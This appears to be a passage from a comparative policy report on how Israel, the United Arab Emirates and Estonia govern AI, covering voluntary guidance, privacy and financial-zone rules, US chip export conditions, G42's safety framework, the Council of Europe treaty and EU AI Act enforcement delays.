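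The cabinet ordered the creation of such a center in February 2023. When the Israel Tech Policy Institute reviewed the published policy, hiring had barely begun and the government hadn't allocated the money. The cabinet also hadn't approved the policy, although the minister had promised to seek its approval. That approval matters because the Innovation Ministry doesn't supervise banks or hospitals, so without a cabinet decision its policy is one ministry's advice to the others.

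In November 2024, Israel's State Comptroller, the government's auditor, reported in *National preparedness in the field of artificial intelligence* that the cabinet had still not approved a comprehensive national plan, six years after the prime minister decided to have one. The Comptroller also found that no single body had overall responsibility for it.

Israel eventually set up a Government Center for AI Regulation and Policy inside the Innovation Ministry, which was setting up a forum of outside experts, according to the Jerusalem Post. But CTech's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI* reports a proposal to transfer the center to a new national AI council under the prime minister, with five posts and 7 million shekels to get the council started. When the government announced the council in September 2025, its budget was 120 million shekels, about $36 million, for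 2025 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). It is unclear from either sum how much would go to advising regulators.

The government also set up the forum of regulators that the policy had recommended. At the forum's second meeting, the Innovation Ministry announced a fund of 1 million shekels (about $300,000) to help regulators run AI sandboxes, The Jerusalem Post reported. Split equally among four regulators, that would be about $75,000 each, which wouldn't pay for much supervised testing. The Justice Ministry had already written a non-binding guide with model clauses for sandbox rules, which the OECD's *Legal Guide for Designing Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) summarises.

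The policy had also called for "immediate measures" to map how regulated firms use AI and what risks follow. It is unclear whether regulators did this. In 2026, Israel started developing a tool, listed in OECD's *AI initiatives from Israel*, that scans regulations to identify what they require and how much compliance costs. The tool may help the government cut unnecessary rules, but it wouldn't show regulators how firms use AI, such as how many banks use it to refuse loans.

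### Advice on finance, fines on privacy

The most detailed sector work is in finance, where an inter-ministerial team issued an interim report and then a final report in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the final report recommends that financial institutions stay responsible for the AI they use, even when an outside supplier provides it. MAS gave Singapore's banks much the same message. The Israeli team also covered explanations, disclosure to customers, human involvement and discrimination, and included a set of risk management tools.

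This is far more useful to the bank with the loan model than the 2023 policy, and it shows that advice to regulators can lead to advice for firms. But it took two years, and the results are still recommendations. The banking supervisor could make them binding through the directives it already issues to banks.

The Privacy Protection Authority has published advice for people who use generative AI privately, warning that their prompts may contain sensitive information. In February 2026 it added a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, methods that let an organisation develop or use AI while exposing less personal data. Both are voluntary. Morrison Foerster's non-exhaustive list includes no AI guidance from the Health Ministry.

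The binding change came from the Privacy Protection Law, which isn't specifically about AI. The Knesset amended it in August 2024, and the changes took effect a year later. The Privacy Protection Authority can now impose fines that may reach millions of shekels, and some organisations must appoint a privacy officer. In April 2025 the authority published draft guidance explaining that the law applies both when a company trains an AI model on personal data and when it uses the model.

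Suppose the bank trained its loan model on records that customers had provided for another purpose. The 2023 policy lists this as a problem for regulators to consider, while the amended law lets the authority investigate and fine the bank. The authority's advice on AI therefore carries more weight than the Innovation Ministry's, much as MAS's carries more weight than IMDA's. But the fines only protect privacy. If the bank had used the data lawfully and its model still turned down too many applicants from one town, the privacy law would do little to help.

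The government's own use of AI remains a weak spot. In June 2026 the State Comptroller described an "innovation paradox": Israel has a strong technology sector but struggles to use AI well in its public services. The Jerusalem Post reports that public bodies were going ahead with AI tools despite gaps in data governance, procurement and planning. The Israel Democracy Institute had warned in 2022 about leaving the public sector out.

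### The 2026 program and the cyber bill

On 16 June 2026 the cabinet approved a National AI Program prepared by the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. According to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026), it includes a goal of 100,000 AI processors, a national quantum computer, training, a strategy for changes in the labour market, and a National AI Institute to connect government with universities, companies and investors. The government's summary lists infrastructure, research, skills, jobs, public services and international partnerships as the main fields, but not regulation.

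The program is also less firm than it sounds. The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, an analysis from August, found no itemised budget. An earlier plan by Jacob Nagel, a retired general, had envisaged spending 25 billion shekels over five years. The directorate hoped to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, but only three had agreed to come. The institute did go ahead, and NEWSru.co.il's *National Institute of Artificial Intelligence Created in Israel* (2026) reported its creation in November.

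For cyber defence, Israel is pursuing binding rules instead. On 8 June, eight days before the cabinet approved the AI program, a National Cyber Defense Bill passed its first reading with no votes against. According to the Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*, the bill would set mandatory security standards for essential organisations and digital service providers, and require them to report significant attacks. Units in each ministry would supervise the organisations in their field, under the professional guidance of the National Cyber Directorate.

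This is close to the structure that Tachlith and the Federmann Center wanted for AI, which they had modeled on a 2018 draft of the cyber law. So the government doesn't object in principle to a central body guiding sector regulators under a binding law. It probably treats cybersecurity and AI differently because of the harm involved. Israel was at war with Iran and under frequent cyberattack, and Ynet's *Government indifference, exposed databases* puts the economic damage at an estimated 12 billion shekels a year, while nobody has a comparable figure for unfair loan models.

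Even so, supporters had been trying to pass a cyber law for more than a decade, and the bill still needed committee work and two more votes as the Knesset ran out of time. In the Knesset's last week, in July, deals over other bills crowded out important economic legislation, according to Globes' *Legislative rush reprieves deserters, omits economic reforms* (2026). A general AI law would probably take even longer, since the cyber bill had no opponents and was aimed at an obvious enemy.

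### A binding treaty that Israel has signed

Israel has taken one step towards binding AI rules, at the international level. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Israel signed that day, although it isn't a member of the organisation. Gila Gamliel, the innovation minister, said the signature made Israel "a full partner in the creation of international policy", according to All Israel News' *Committed to 'responsible innovation and human rights values,' Israel signs global treaty*.

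The treaty binds states, which must then pass laws or take other measures at home. Each state must apply it to public authorities and to private companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, people must have enough information to challenge its decisions and a way to complain. States must also assess risks, consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights, and give oversight to independent bodies with the necessary powers and resources.

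States have looser duties for other private companies. They must address the risks, but can either apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and states needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It has no fines. States report on what they have done, with the first report due within two years, and settle disagreements by negotiation.

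Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't bind a country until it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories in late October 2026, counting the EU as one, and only the EU had ratified. Israel hadn't ratified or declared how it would deal with private companies, a declaration Norway made on the day it signed.

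The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, including three member states, the treaty wouldn't take effect until 1 April 2027, and then only for those that had ratified it.

Ratifying the treaty would change more for Israel's public bodies than for its companies. The government could probably present its sector guidance as "other appropriate measures" for private firms and carry on much as before. But outside national security work, it would have to apply the treaty's principles to ministries, the police and local authorities, which the 2023 policy left out. It would also have to name independent overseers with real powers, so an advisory center inside a ministry wouldn't qualify.

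## The United Arab Emirates: charters, a free-zone rule and chip conditions

The UAE announced a federal law on AI on 8 December 2026, but it covers the government's own systems and exempts private companies. Most companies in the UAE therefore have only voluntary guidance on AI, much as firms in Singapore do. The exceptions are companies in a Dubai financial zone with its own binding rule and the few large enough to need many American chips, which come with conditions set by the US government. Unlike the UAE law, Israel's 2023 policy addressed the private sector and left out the state.

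### A law for the government's own AI

If the law on import permits names an official as the person who decides, a ministry that uses an AI agent to make the decision could be acting unlawfully. According to the newspaper Al Bayan (2026), the new decree-law removes this obstacle for all federal bodies, so the government doesn't have to amend each law separately.

In return, the ministry has to assess the agent's risks before and during use and check that it suits the task. The agent can't take over an official's discretion. If every importer with three valid documents is entitled to a permit, the agent can presumably check the documents and issue one, but if an official has to weigh up the importer's record, the agent may only analyse the case and recommend an answer. When AI plays a substantial part in a decision with legal effects on someone, the ministry has to tell that person, unless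 secrecy or security prevents it. The person keeps any existing right of appeal.

The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that the law requires human review of what AI systems decide and recommend. The amount of review could vary widely, because it only has to be proportionate to the use, the risk and the system's independence, and can take different forms. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 permits a month would take 833 hours, the work of about five full-time staff, while checking a 5% sample would take 42 hours. Ministries will have good reason to prefer samples, because in May 2026 the Cabinet set a target of moving at least half of government services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to GovCon Exec. The Cabinet will also write the general rules on how ministries use and supervise these systems.

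The law exempts systems that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, and can't choose a course of action or carry it out with other tools. The exemption is sensible for a program that drafts letters, but it also seems to cover a model that recommends refusing a permit, as long as an official confirms the refusal. The importer would then have no right under this law to learn that a model was involved. Neither Al Bayan nor TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* mentions a penalty for a ministry that breaks the rules.

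One clause could eventually apply to private business. It lets the Cabinet regulate the use of AI in some professions that federal bodies oversee, without a new statute, if the head of one of those bodies proposes it.

The government hasn't explained in any detail why it stopped at its own systems. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that public consultations are not standard procedure in the UAE. The reasons for Israel's and Singapore's choices are much easier to examine, because Israel's critics had a draft to criticize and Singapore's ministers have to answer questions in parliament.

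### Charters and checklists

Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, published AI ethics principles and guidelines in 2019, at about the time Singapore released its first framework. The principles are grouped under ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. The guidelines explain how to make a system fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. Organisations that build or run AI systems can assess them against the guidelines with an online tool, which, like the AI Verify checklist, depends on honest answers.

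The federal government followed in 2024 with a charter on the development and use of AI. Chambers' *Building the World's First AI-Native Government* lists 12 principles in it, including fairness, privacy, reliability and human control. The charter is shorter and more general than Singapore's frameworks. A clothes shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds would learn from it that people should stay in control, but not which refunds an employee should approve.

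Neither the charter nor Dubai's tool requires anyone to report on its use, so the authorities cannot easily count the organisations that follow them. Singapore does have figures, though they are weak evidence.

Banks get more specific advice. The central bank (CBUAE) and three other financial regulators have adopted joint guidelines on new technologies. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the guidelines as non-binding, and CBUAE calls them principles accompanied by more detailed guidance. The regulators license the firms they advise, so banks have the same reason to follow the guidelines as banks in Singapore do.

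One of the four, the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), later published *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on frontier AI and cyber attacks. It covers how firms should control what agents can access and how they recover when an agent fails, but it carries a notice that it is not guidance and doesn't signal any supervisory requirement. The share of firms in the authority's zone that use AI rose from 33% in 2024 to 52%, according to ANI's *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026).

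There is even less on general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found that a 2025 UAE white paper on responsible AI defines the term but contains no provisions for such models. They also looked for duties to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI and found none at the federal level, in Dubai or in its financial zone.

### Regulation 10

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a free zone with its own courts and data protection law. It has more than 2,500 firms and 25,000 professionals, according to DIFC's overview of its data protection rules. In September 2023 it added Regulation 10 to those rules to cover systems that process personal data with some autonomy.

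If a lender in the zone rents a loan-scoring system from a foreign developer, DIFC (2023) treats the lender as the "deployer" because it benefits from the system, even if the developer hosts and supervises it. The lender takes on the legal duties of whoever controls the data. Singapore's MAS took the same approach to banks that use other companies' AI.

The lender has to tell applicants, when they first use the service, that a system processes their data, for what purposes and with what safeguards. If applicants ask, the lender must show them evidence that the system calls in a person when its output might discriminate. It also has to keep a register of how it uses such systems. The system can set new purposes for the data only within limits that people have defined, so it couldn't start using loan applications to sell insurance on its own.

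Companies often say they can't explain a model without giving away trade secrets, and Israel's 2023 policy allows them to explain less for this reason. Regulation 10 lets the lender redact what it must to protect its intellectual property, but the Commissioner of Data Protection, who enforces the rules, can demand the full version and order changes to the redactions. This is better because the regulator can check whether the redacted material is a trade secret.

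Regulation 10 also gives some force to voluntary principles. The lender's notice has to list the codes or principles behind the system's design, which can include Dubai's own. A firm can safely ignore Dubai's ethics principles, but Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) warns that misstatements about the listed codes or principles may trigger an investigation.

The strictest part covers high-risk processing, which here means using new technology in a way that materially increases the risk to people or makes their rights harder to exercise. Nobody may use a system commercially for this unless four conditions hold:

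- the Commissioner has set audit and certification requirements for such systems
- the system meets them
- it processes data only for purposes that people have defined or approved
- the firm has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, a role modelled on the data protection officer

The text joins these conditions with "and", but Mayer Brown's summary leaves out the second and joins the rest with "or". If "or" were correct, our lender could satisfy the rule just by having people define the system's purposes. Under the "and" reading, the lender couldn't use a high-risk system at all until the Commissioner had set the requirements, however careful it was. The text supports the "and" reading, so Regulation 10 seems to have banned every commercial high-risk system in the zone when it took effect, probably unintentionally.

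It is unclear when that ban ended. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* describes a certification framework that DIFC had published, though the bodies that would issue the certificates still needed approval. In January 2026, Mayer Brown still expected guidance on certification later that year.

DIFC was also slow to enforce Regulation 10. Waystone reports that it planned to start early in 2026, more than two years after the regulation became law. During that time the regulation was binding but worked much like voluntary guidance. Neither Mayer Brown in January nor the law firm Hadef & Partners in the summer mentions a penalty under it.

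The Commissioner can impose fines of $25,000 to $50,000 for failures such as skipping a mandatory impact assessment, with further action possible, according to Bird & Bird's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law*. People can also sue under the data protection law, as Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* (2025) explains, and a lender may worry more about those suits. If 1,000 rejected applicants each won $500, the lender would owe $500,000, ten times the highest of those fines.

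DIFC has promoted Regulation 10 as an attraction for business and entered it for an international privacy award in the innovation category. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) describes a "plug and play" environment in which firms can build on whichever recognised principles they already use. The zone was presenting itself as common ground between rules made elsewhere, much as Singapore does.

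In mid-2026 DIFC proposed to take this further. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* explains that a new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside certificates, so a firm certified under a recognised scheme abroad might not have to start again in Dubai. Other amendments would add safety to the design principles and require every firm to make someone responsible for compliance. The consultation closed on 18 July.

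### Outside the zone

The same loan-scoring system faces different rules a few streets away.

| Who runs the system | Main binding rules | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| A federal ministry | The December 2026 decree-law | Reviewers and appeal bodies, where the law provides them |
| A lender on the mainland | The federal data protection law, and banking law | The new AI and Data Authority, and the central bank |
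| A lender in DIFC | Regulation 10 and DIFC's data protection law | The Commissioner, and applicants through the courts |

The mainland lender's data protection duties are less demanding than they look. The federal law took effect in January 2022, but Al Tamimi's *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data* notes that by mid-2026 the government still hadn't issued the regulations on compliance and enforcement. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE’s New AI and Data Regulator Raises Compliance Stakes for Businesses* adds that the law had no fully working supervisor until the government created the AI and Data Authority in June.

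The state has moved faster on media. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council warned that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval broke its content standards and could bring fines. The Emirati rule has no time limit and protects the state's own image, while Singapore's deepfake ban lasts a few weeks and covers only realistic fakes of election candidates.

A child safety law also took effect in January 2026, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, January 2026* (2026). It requires online platforms to protect children with measures such as age checks and content filters. An app that offers a chatbot to teenagers would probably have to comply, although this isn't an AI law. In Singapore, IMDA's advice on chatbot disclosure is still voluntary.

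Like Singapore, the UAE legislates against harms that are easy to describe and that someone within its jurisdiction can prevent, but the two countries target different harms.

### Promoter and regulator

The UAE has a much bigger stake in AI companies than the other three countries do. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government body, builds the Falcon models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds models and data centres. A regulator that tried to discipline G42 would be confronting one of the most powerful people in the state.

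The new AI and Data Authority combines the government's AI office, its digital government department and the data protection office. It reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), and the minister for AI leads it. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* lists increasing AI's direct contribution to GDP among the authority's tasks. The same body will therefore enforce privacy law against AI companies and try to make the industry grow.

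In the UAE, a privacy complaint against a state-backed firm could go to officials whose success depends partly on that firm. Israel's Innovation Ministry has a similar conflict of interest, but it doesn't own the companies.

The conflict may do less harm than it sounds, because the government, as an owner, could tell G42 to test its models more thoroughly without passing a law. But outsiders wouldn't know whether it had done so. Al Tamimi also points out that the Authority's importance depends on whether it gets powers to make rules, supervise and enforce, which its announcement didn't settle.

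Other parts of the UAE's regulatory system are also designed to permit new AI products. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* describes a 2018 law that creates interim licences for testing and expanding them.

### The conditions on American chips

Since October 2023, American companies have needed a government licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. Washington mainly worried that the chips, or computing time on them, would end up with Chinese companies. G42 had close ties with China, and in December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides.

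In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about the secure and responsible development of AI, but their announcement didn't include the text of these assurances. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a partnership that included a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's summary, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including strong protections against the diversion of US technology. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

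In November 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it had authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that the company met strict security and reporting requirements, which the announcement didn't list. The department's 2024 scheme for pre-approving foreign data centres gives an idea of what Washington looks for: information about customers, physical and digital security, regular reports and on-site reviews by American officials.

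These conditions bind G42 much more tightly than any Emirati guidance on AI. If a GB300 costs $40,000, a rough assumption, the authorisation covers purchases worth $1.4 billion. G42 wouldn't lose that money if the US government refused the next licence, but it would have data centres without the chips to fill them. The charter has no penalty. The conditions also reverse the usual position of a small state, because they let a foreign government make an Emirati company change its business.

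G42's break with Chinese suppliers is the clearest case in the UAE of outside pressure changing an AI company's behaviour. The company is unlikely to have wanted to replace working equipment for its own sake.

The American chip conditions cover who gets the chips and how safe they are from theft, so they do little for ordinary users. A data centre could meet every published American requirement and still run a loan model that turns down too many applicants from one town. The requirements might help with one frontier risk, since the security that keeps chips from being diverted may also make it harder to steal a model.

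American conditions also change with American politics. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, just before companies had to comply. Washington wants Emirati investment and Nvidia wants the sales, so G42 might keep its licence after a minor breach. The threat of losing it is probably strongest on China, where both American parties agree.

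### What G42 promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge about the severe risks of the most capable models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. If a company couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

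G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, just in time to meet the deadline. The Technology Innovation Institute missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

G42's framework starts with two dangers, that a model could help with biological weapons or with cyber attacks. The company checks whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability and, if it is, tests it in more depth. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft. G42 has to restrict the model's release if it can't provide the safeguards against misuse, and pause further development if it can't provide those against theft. An internal governance board oversees this process, and G42 has promised yearly outside reviews.

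G42's framework is fairly strong for a voluntary document because it sets out in advance what would make the company stop, and it is much more specific than the federal charter. But G42 sets the thresholds, runs the tests and appoints the board. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the published frameworks of 12 companies, including G42's, and gave none of them more than 35%. SaferAI graded only the documents, so even a high mark wouldn't have shown that a company followed its framework. An outside review of G42's conduct would be more informative, but only if the company published the result.

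The promise of a framework for very dangerous models has also required little so far, since Schwab and colleagues found no Emirati developer above the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations.

The chips could change that. If G42 used all 35,000 of them to train a single model, and each ran at 30% of a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the model would pass 10^26 operations in about six weeks. G42 would then have to decide whether to honour a pause that might leave more than a billion dollars' worth of hardware idle. No Emirati law on AI would require it to pause.

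## Estonia: national guidance under a binding European law

Estonia can't choose between guidance and rules as freely as Singapore, Israel and the UAE can. In 2019 it decided that it didn't need a general AI law, but five years later the EU adopted one that applies directly in every member state. Estonia's own policy still consists mostly of plans, free software and advice, but their purpose has shifted towards helping organisations use AI within the EU law.

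### The law Estonia decided against

Estonian officials call an AI application a "kratt", after a folklore creature built from household objects to work for its owner. A kratt could harm people if left unattended, so the name suited a debate about liability. According to Sifted, a task force had been considering a "kratt law" since 2016. The most discussed idea was to give algorithms their own legal status, as companies have. In *AI and the Kratt momentum*, Invest in Estonia expected a bill on algorithmic liability to reach parliament by June 2019.

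In May 2019, Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), a group of experts led by the economy ministry and the Government Office, concluded that the foundations of Estonian law were sound and that the country did not need a separate AI law, or "kratt act". It argued that AI systems are tools that carry out tasks people set for them. The experts knew of no system with intentions independent of humans, so they saw no need for the law to stop treating humans as the ones it regulates.

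The task force thought that giving robots legal status would create only an illusion of legal certainty. If a company's delivery robot injured a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian might have to sue a machine that owns nothing. The task force wanted the law to treat the robot's actions as the company's, because whoever benefits from self-learning software should bear the risk of its mistakes, even unpredictable ones. The company could then try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer. The task force left open whether the company should be liable even if it had been careful. Estonian law already has such strict liability for especially dangerous things, and the task force preferred to let judges decide case by case when it should cover AI.

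They did want narrower changes. They wanted to stop the state from escaping liability by blaming the developer or faulty data when a public body's AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit. They also wanted to drop rules that needlessly required a human, such as some signature requirements, and to review the burden of proof on consumers, who may find it technically impossible to show how a product caused their injury. But they rejected a central register of autonomous systems as "unreasonable anticipatory regulation" and preferred open standards.

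The government agreed. Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI* quotes its statement that "there is no need for a separate 'kratt' act", although it would have to adjust existing legislation. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020), by a Supreme Court judge and a Justice Ministry adviser, reports that in 2019 parliament had already allowed automated decisions on tax, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, and that a broader bill on automated decisions was planned by June 2020. The national strategy for 2024 to 2026 still listed that reform as future work.

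The idea of a kratt law came back briefly. The Baltic Course reported that officials had circulated their intention to draft one and that the e-Estonia Council, which oversees digital policy, would return to it in October. It also reported that the EU planned its own legislation for the following year, which is probably the main reason the Estonian law went no further. A national statute might have lasted only until the European one replaced it, and Estonian companies would have had to adapt twice.

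### Plans, tools and an audit

The cabinet adopted Estonia's first national AI strategy on 25 July 2019. It listed actions to spread the use of AI, train people and adjust the law. The Estonian government (2019) promised to give the e-Estonia Council a yearly overview of progress. The third plan covers 2024 to 2026 and sets aside €60 million. Of this, €12 million is for building AI tools and the rest is for supporting work such as research and language technology. A white paper on data and AI runs to 2030.

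Unlike Singapore, Estonia has an independent count of how many organisations use what the state provides. The National Audit Office (Riigikontroll) published it in May 2025 in *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes*, an overview of AI in the public sector. The auditors sent a questionnaire to 58 public bodies, and 48 replied.

| What the auditors looked at | What they found |
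|---|---|
| AI tools on the government's public list | More than 130, though nobody had updated the list for two or three years |
| Public bodies that had built an AI tool | 20 of 48 |
| AI tools in active use at those bodies | Fewer than 30 |
| Public bodies using Bürokratt, the state's shared chatbot | 10, after more than €6 million of development |
| Public bodies that use or have used ChatGPT | 35 of 48 |
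| Public bodies with no plan or goals for AI | 37 of 48 |

The list of 130 included abandoned tools and, according to specialists the auditors interviewed, several that weren't AI at all. The government had counted 16 tools in 2019 and predicted 50 the next year. Its list kept growing while the number in use stayed small. The auditors found that the economy ministry had never compiled a report on how far it had carried out its AI plans.

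Some of the tools are useful. The agricultural agency uses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown the fields for which they claim subsidies. Sifted puts the saving at €665,000 and the accuracy at more than 85%. Inspectors had previously reached less than 10% of the farmland. The tax authority has models for detecting fraudulent VAT refunds, and the unemployment fund has one for estimating a client's chance of finding work within six months. The OECD also lists an assistant that helps parliament's staff search legislation. But Riigikontroll concluded that most tools were still on trial and brought no substantial savings, better services or faster decisions.

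Bürokratt, Estonia's state chatbot, cost about €600,000 for each public body using it, though that figure will fall if more join. More than three times as many public bodies used ChatGPT, which the state did not have to build. A government that wants to influence how officials use AI would therefore do better to focus on advice about foreign products than on its own chatbot.

The main security advice is in E-ITS, the information security standard that the State Information System Authority maintains for public bodies. It now has an AI section with 22 measures, including checking a model's inputs and outputs, protecting confidential data and preparing for incidents. Responsibility falls mainly on the IT department. Of the bodies that replied to the auditors, 29 said they assessed the risks of AI, and 22 of those did a separate analysis. Most of the responding bodies that had built tools checked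 the quality afterwards, through user feedback or by looking at results. The authority also offers a free program that removes personal details from text, one of several components that companies can reuse and adapt. The audit didn't measure use by companies.

Of the 20 bodies that had built AI tools, 80% named poor data as an obstacle, 65% funding and 60% a lack of technical knowledge. Half named legal restrictions, mainly data protection rules, which limit the use of personal data for training and running AI. Many public bodies didn't know these rules well enough, so they delayed projects or gave up. The auditors recommended more guidelines, training and advice from the state. Singapore often uses guidance where it has no rule, while Estonian officials also need guidance to find out what existing rules allow.

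The testbed that Estonia announced in February 2026 has the same purpose. According to BABL AI's *Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development* (2026), public and private organisations can use it to try out AI systems, including high-risk ones, before releasing them. Lehtmets also describes a proposed amendment, due to take effect on 1 May 2026, that would promote AI by requiring ministries to consider whether automation or AI could be part of the solution each time they start work on a new law.

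### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI and separate duties for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2025).

| Kind of AI | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Software that reads employees' emotions at work | Don't sell or use it | 2 February 2025 |
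| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Document the model, and manage severe risks if it is among the most capable | 2 August 2025 |
| AI that talks to people or generates content | A shop's chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Software that ranks job applicants | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
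| High-risk AI in regulated products | AI in a medical scanner | Much the same, alongside product safety law | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Nothing specific | |

For example, a company in Tartu that sells software for ranking job applicants will have until December 2027 to check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and make sure a recruiter can overrule the ranking. It can assess its own compliance, because outside assessment is compulsory only for some biometric systems and for products that already need it under safety law. It must also register the software in an EU database. According to Pinsent Masons, the 2026 changes kept the registration duty even for some providers who think the high-risk rules don't apply to them.

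According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, each member state must name several authorities. A market surveillance authority polices AI systems on the market. It could demand the Tartu company's documents, order it to fix the software or take it off sale. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that carry out outside assessments. The state must also list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality. These bodies can ask for documentation about high-risk systems.

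The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so member states don't. It can demand information from a developer and test the model. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and, since August 2026, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An Estonian inspector who traced a fault in the recruitment software to an American model would have to ask the Commission to deal with the developer.

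### An enforcer still to be appointed

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's tracker, updated on 17 June 2026, Estonia had still appointed neither. It had only listed the three bodies that protect fundamental rights, as every member state had. It therefore had no enforcement staff to count, although the Act requires each state to give its authorities adequate money, equipment and people.

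Most EU states were late too. Nine had named both authorities, 12 had made some progress, and six, including Estonia, had named none. A small population doesn't explain the delay. Malta, which has fewer than half as many people as Estonia, had finished, as had Cyprus, Slovenia and Lithuania, while Germany and France were still working on legislation. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, a model that would also have suited Estonia.

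Even once an authority exists, having few experts may make its work harder. Ten inspectors would give Estonia one for every 140,000 people, and Germany would need about 600 to match that. But ten people would struggle to cover recruitment, credit, education, policing and medical devices, which need different expertise.

The delay matters most for the rules that already apply. In March 2025, an Estonian employer that installed software to read its staff's emotions was breaking the Act, but 15 months later Estonia had not appointed an authority to enforce the ban. The data protection inspectorate might have acted under privacy law, but the ban itself depended largely on voluntary compliance, much like Regulation 10 in Dubai's financial zone before its regulator began to enforce it. The postponement of the high-risk rules gave Estonia more time, since an authority appointed in early 2027 would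 still have most of a year to prepare for them.

### Estonia's view on delay

Estonia's cabinet approved its position on the EU's digital simplification package on 12 February 2026, and the Government Office (Riigikantselei) sent it to parliament as *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026). The ministers supported postponing the high-risk rules to give the Commission more time to write standards and guidelines, and said that public bodies and companies needed enough time afterwards to comply. They asked the EU to treat the delay as one of the most urgent parts of the package. They also wanted "fixed application deadlines" (in translation) instead of flexible ones, so that everyone would know when the rules would start.

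Estonia did not want every rule weakened. The cabinet opposed a proposal under which people could see the data an organisation holds on them only if they asked for data protection purposes. It would let developers use sensitive personal data to find bias in AI systems, but only with safeguards and a justification. It also objected to writing AI into the EU's general data protection law, which it wanted to keep technology-neutral. The task force had made a similar argument in 2019 when it advised against a kratt act.

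On enforcement, the cabinet accepted that the AI Office should supervise general-purpose models and AI systems on very large platforms. But it wanted the office to handle only cross-border and systemic risks that a member state couldn't handle alone, and not to duplicate national supervision. The principle is reasonable, but it depends on national supervision, and the government was six months late in naming its own supervisor.

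Other governments were divided. At a ministers' meeting in June 2025, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, a Czech deputy minister proposed a two-year delay for every part of the AI Act that hadn't yet taken effect. Spain's minister, Oscar López Águeda, said it was about "synchronizing our clocks", not "stopping any clock". He supported simplification but not deregulation.

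The strongest opposition to a delay came from members of the European Parliament. Dataconomy's *Why the EU’s landmark AI Act might not go as planned* (2025) reports that Michael McNamara pressed the Commission on what it wanted to postpone and for how long, and warned that a delay could undermine useful parts of the law. Kim van Sparrentak wanted the Commission to show that it was committed to the Act, and criticised it for listening to President Trump's call to halt the law.

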